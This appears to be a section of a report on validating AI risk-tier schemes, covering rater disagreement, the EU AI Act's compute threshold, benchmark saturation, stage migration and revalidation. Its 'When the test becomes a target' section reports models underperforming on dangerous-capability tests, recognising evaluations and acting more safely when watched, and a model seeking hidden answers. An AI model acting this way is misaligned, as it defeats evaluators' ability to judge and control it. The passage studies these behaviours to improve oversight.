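Tiers can seem to overlap for several reasons, only one of which justifies merging them. Doctors often confuse tiers of heart failure, for example, even though the patients differ. The New York Heart Association (NYHA) divides patients into four classes by how much their symptoms limit physical activity. The limitation is "slight" in class II and "marked" in class III, and doctors have to decide what those words mean. In earlier studies, two doctors chose the same class only about 55 per cent of the time.

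Severo, Gaio and colleagues (2011), in *Indirect calibration between clinical observers*, studied 265 people in Porto with breathlessness. Each saw one doctor, who asked four standard questions, such as how many flights of stairs the patient could climb, and then assigned a class. The share of patients each doctor put in class II ranged from 29 to 83 per cent.

The researchers used the standard questions to estimate where each of seven doctors drew the boundaries. They calculated that if all seven had classified the same patients, a typical pair would have agreed on 65 per cent of them, and one pair on only 30 per cent. But once they allowed for each doctor's boundaries, the estimated severity of a patient's symptoms typically predicted the doctor's choice of class 88 per cent of the time. The doctors drew the boundaries in different places, but each applied their own fairly consistently.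 The estimates of the II–III boundaries are less certain than those of the I–II boundaries, because only 23 patients were in class III or IV.

Patients in classes II and III differ as groups. In *Use of Free-Living Step Count Monitoring for Heart Failure Functional Classification*, Baril, Bromberg and colleagues (2019) gave activity trackers to 50 patients in Toronto for two weeks. The median daily step count was 5,729 in class II and 3,541 in class III (P = 0.04). The researchers counted four patients whom doctors had described as "II/III" as class III. The study was small, and the researchers did not adjust for the many comparisons they ran. Still, the result is a reason to clarify the boundary before considering merging the classes, because merging them would discard a difference that affects patients' daily lives.

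The table sets out the main possibilities for an AI scheme.

| What the checks show | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree, and outcomes differ by less than the margin | The boundary makes no practical difference | Merge the tiers |
| Raters disagree, but outcomes differ on average | Raters interpret the boundary differently | Redefine the boundary |
| The range of plausible differences is wide | There are too few cases | Collect more evidence |
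| Members share only a lack of evidence | The tier combines cases from its neighbours | Label them "undetermined" and retest them |

Analysts who merge two tiers must also choose safeguards for the merged tier. Applying the cost rule to its harm rate can help. If the result is close to a boundary for action, keeping the stricter tier's safeguards is safer until more data arrive.

Designers can redefine a boundary by copying the method from Porto and giving every evaluator the same few factual questions. For an AI agent, they might ask whether it can spend money without approval or run code on the open internet. The answers could determine the tier directly or show which evaluators are stricter than others. Either would be more useful than asking evaluators to agree on what "moderate autonomy" means.

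More evidence helps only if it addresses the doubt about a model's tier. Cacioli's simulated models left the middle tier when they made more errors, so a longer test would have helped only if it was hard enough to produce those errors. In the corrected study, two real models kept about 96 per cent of their wrong answers, but they made only 24 and 27 errors. The scheme needs between 35 and 139 errors to classify a model as Invalid on these grounds, depending on the share of wrong answers the model keeps. Similarly, ten tasks near the boundary of an AI risk tier may do more to settle a model's place than a hundred easy ones.

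An "undetermined" label describes the evidence, not the amount of risk, so analysts shouldn't include it when they test whether outcomes worsen from tier to tier. Until they are retested, undetermined systems should have the stricter safeguards, like models only suspected of being High. If retesting moves most of them into the neighbouring tiers, the scheme probably never needed a middle tier. If many keep getting results between those of the neighbouring tiers, designers have a reason to create a middle tier and define it by what those systems have in common.

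## Why a valid scheme stops being valid

Tiers that reflect real differences between models today may not do so in two years. The score used to assign models to tiers can stop tracking danger, tests can become too easy, and developers can learn what the tests reward. The tier names stay the same, so the change is easy to miss.

### The EU's compute threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act uses training computation as a proxy for a model's capability. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends estimating this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) by the number of text fragments used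 in training, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion fragments, the result is 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues think legislators probably chose 10^25 operations to capture the models that were at that level when they drafted the law. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Compute was a reasonable proxy for capability because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it without seeing how the model works.

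The connection between training compute and capability has since weakened. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a model can now pass the threshold of 10^25 operations and still be far behind the leading models. Grok-3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 46 times that amount. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model as capable as GPT-4 would take 2.6 × 10^24 operations after three years, about a quarter of the threshold. Newer models also gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer, which adds nothing to their training compute. The threshold can therefore include weak models and miss strong ones.

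By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below but couldn't rule out. Some of these estimates are rough, because when developers disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Even if all of those were among the 33, the other 13 to 23 didn't belong on the list.

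The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* in the EU's Code of Practice said in an accompanying statement that they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They wanted the European Commission to use its existing powers, for example by raising the threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or adding capability criteria.

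Epoch's 33 models came from only 12 developers, so the number of companies was still within the range the drafters had assumed, even though the number of models was not. But both numbers were likely to grow, and raising the threshold once wouldn't solve the problem for long. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, but if the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing by a factor of 4.5 a year, it will grow tenfold in about 18 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030.

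Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate from Epoch would have exceeded it. The six include Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is newer and more capable, would have fallen below the threshold. A moving threshold keeps the number of models covered manageable, but it doesn't make compute a better measure of capability, and it would make planning harder for developers.

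The Commission has been slow to act. In July 2025, it planned to brief EU governments on updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. That November, the industry group CCIA complained that the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments, had failed to raise the "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). In April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

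The Omnibus took effect in July 2026. It postponed duties for many high-risk systems but not for systemic-risk models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). On August 2, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. In September, Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25, although it requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

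A company can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. These exceptions limit the damage from a poor threshold, but they apply to one model at a time, and the first depends on companies being willing to argue their case.

To check whether a proxy has drifted, analysts should regularly measure the capability of some models on both sides of the boundary. They need to know what share of the models above the boundary are still among the most capable, and what share of the most capable models are above it. If the first share falls, evaluators are wasting more time on less capable models, and if the second falls, the boundary is missing more dangerous models. OpenAI's proposal to base thresholds mainly on perplexity would need the same check. Toh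 and Jain conclude that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling" for a model's tier. High compute is a good reason to look closely at a model, but low compute doesn't show that it is safe.

Another study for the Joint Research Centre, in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes identifying high-impact models from their results on a varied set of benchmarks. This would be closer to what the Act is meant to capture, but benchmarks also become less useful over time.

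### Tests that become too easy

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. But in 14 months, Tier 4 had clearly gone from too hard for nearly every model to too easy for the best one.

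A saturated test can no longer divide the best models into tiers. Suppose one model's capability is 1 unit higher than another's, and their scores follow the S-shaped equation used for the common index, with a slope of 1. If the weaker model's capability equals the test's difficulty, the two will score 50 and 73 per cent, and about 90 tasks are enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the weaker model is 4 units above the test's difficulty, they will score 98.2 and 99.3 per cent, and the same chance of detecting the difference will require about 2,000 tasks.

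Mistakes in the test also matter more as scores approach the maximum. If 2 per cent of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 98 per cent, and the remaining gaps between models may have nothing to do with ability. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that its corrections addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

Saturation is a particular problem for a safety scheme because developers often use a model's failure on a hard test to show that it is not yet dangerous. Once every new model passes, the test can't support that claim, even if the models still couldn't carry out a real attack. The developer then has to treat all of them as dangerous or find a harder test.

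Evaluators should check where the leading models score relative to the boundary. They should start preparing a replacement test when the best models reach perhaps 80 per cent, and should give both tests to the same models while the old one still distinguishes between them. They can then use the shared results to find the equivalent boundary on the new test. Suppose the boundary is 60 per cent on a test with a difficulty of 2, which corresponds to a capability of 2.41 on the common index. On a new test with a difficulty of 4 and the same slope, a model at that boundary would score only 17 per cent. If the evaluators kept the boundary at 60 per cent, a model would need a capability of 4.41 to cross it, and many dangerous models would drop into the lower tier.

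### Stage migration

Moving a system from one tier to another can change the average outcome in both tiers, even if no system's outcome changes. Suppose three systems in a lower tier cause losses of $2 million, $4 million and $9 million, and three in an upper tier cause losses of $12 million, $15 million and $18 million. The average loss is $5 million in the lower tier and $15 million in the upper tier. If evaluators move the $9 million system to the upper tier, the averages fall to $3 million and $13.5 million. Both tiers now look safer, but the total loss is still $60 million.

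This happens whenever the case that moves is worse than the average of the tier it leaves and better than that of the tier it joins. The gap between the averages can also widen, here from $10 million to $10.5 million. An analyst judging by that gap might conclude that the new boundary separates the tiers better, but the share of variation that the tiers explain falls slightly, from 77 to 76 per cent.

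Doctors call this stage migration, or the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the comedian about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to. *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) reported that lung cancer patients treated in 1977 survived longer within each stage than patients treated at the same hospitals in the 1950s and early 1960s. But newer scans had found small, symptomless spread in some of the 1977 patients and moved them to higher stages. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which the scans couldn't affect, survival in the two periods was similar.

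Better testing of AI models could have the same effect. In the invented example below, testers find new ways to bring out models' abilities and, as a result, move 20 systems from the lower tier to the upper one. Three of those 20 systems cause harm.

| | Caused harm under the old tiers | Caused harm under the new tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | 5 of 100 (5%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Upper tier | 20 of 50 (40%) | 23 of 70 (33%) |
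| All systems | 25 of 150 (17%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |

A company that lowered the boundary between two tiers could truthfully announce that it had halved the rate of harm in its lower tier. Raising a boundary would have the opposite effect. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, and models with more compute tend to cause more harm, average harm could rise both among models classified as having systemic risk and among the rest. Critics might then blame the change for making AI more dangerous.

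Analysts can detect stage migration by looking at the rate for all systems together, which reassignment can't affect. They should also classify the earlier systems under the new rules before comparing years. If the improvement within tiers then disappears, it came from the reassignment.

### When the test becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. A compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Erben and colleagues warn that each legal definition of training compute encourages designs that technically comply but avoid its purpose. For example, a developer could train ten models with 0.9 × 10^25 operations each and combine them into one. The total is nine times the 10^25 threshold, but Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which is below it. They had seen no sign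 of developers doing this on any scale and would reconsider the rule if that changed.

Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, on tasks like those in a test, which raises its score more than its ability to do anything else. For dangerous capabilities, the temptation is to lower the score, and Zhou and colleagues' warning about models that fail chosen tasks applies here. Evaluators can look for both problems by keeping a private test of the same difficulty as the public one. If earlier models scored about the same on both tests and a new model scores 80 per cent on the public test and 60 per cent on the private one, its developer has probably trained it towards the public test.

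Even an honest developer may have a model that behaves differently when tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a concordance of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being tested. These experiments used models that are more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better at recognising tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's search for hidden answers also suggests that some models pay close attention to how testers will score them.

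Models can appear to get safer over time just because they get better at recognising tests. Suppose a model breaks its instructions on 2 per cent of tasks when it recognises a test and on 10 per cent when it doesn't. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will observe a rate of 3.6 per cent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95 per cent, they will observe 2.4 per cent. In real use, both models break their instructions on 10 per cent of tasks.

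To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers can give it the same task in more and less realistic versions, and compare test results with records of real use. A large difference means the test result shouldn't determine the tier. A small difference is less conclusive, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

### A routine for revalidation

To tell changes in the models from changes in the testing, evaluators can keep a private set of anchor tasks and a few retired models, and rerun those models on the tasks at every review. Suppose a retired model solved 40 per cent of the anchor tasks last year and solves 55 per cent with this year's tools, while a new model solves 70 per cent. Half of the 30-point rise then comes from the tools. That half is still a real increase in capability, because attackers can use better tools too, and the retired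 model may itself belong in a higher tier. Anchor tasks eventually leak or become too easy, so evaluators should replace them gradually, changing only a few between reviews.

A developer should also decide in advance when to reassess a model. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to running a full assessment before release and lighter tests throughout the model's life. They define when to run the lighter tests, using triggers such as elapsed time, training compute, the number of users or the tools available to the model. They must also add a new top tier if the model has reached the existing one.

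Reviews on fixed dates aren't enough, because an important change can come the day after one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, a cyber rating might hold only while a model can't run code on the open internet. The paper also proposes combining periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as company governance with extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of anything that changes daily. Modified versions of a model need their own assessment. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from an openly available model for less than $200, so a rating that relies on such training is a poor guide to modified copies.

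When the rules change, evaluators should rescore old models under the new rules and, for at least one review, new models under the old ones. Publishing both sets of tiers would let outsiders see which models changed tier and whether an apparent improvement is only stage migration. If a retired model is no longer available, its original test records may be enough to rescore it, provided the evaluators kept the result of each task as well as the total.

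Whoever changes a boundary should record the reason. The Code requires signatories to keep a changelog that describes how and why they updated their framework, with a version number and date. Erben and colleagues list several legitimate reasons to move a compute threshold. A regulator might lower it because algorithms have become more efficient, or raise it because society has better defences or because the regulator has too few staff to assess every model. Models of a given size become less dangerous when defences improve, but not when the regulator is short of staff. In that case, the regulator should bring the models that dropped below the threshold back into scope once it has enough staff to assess them.
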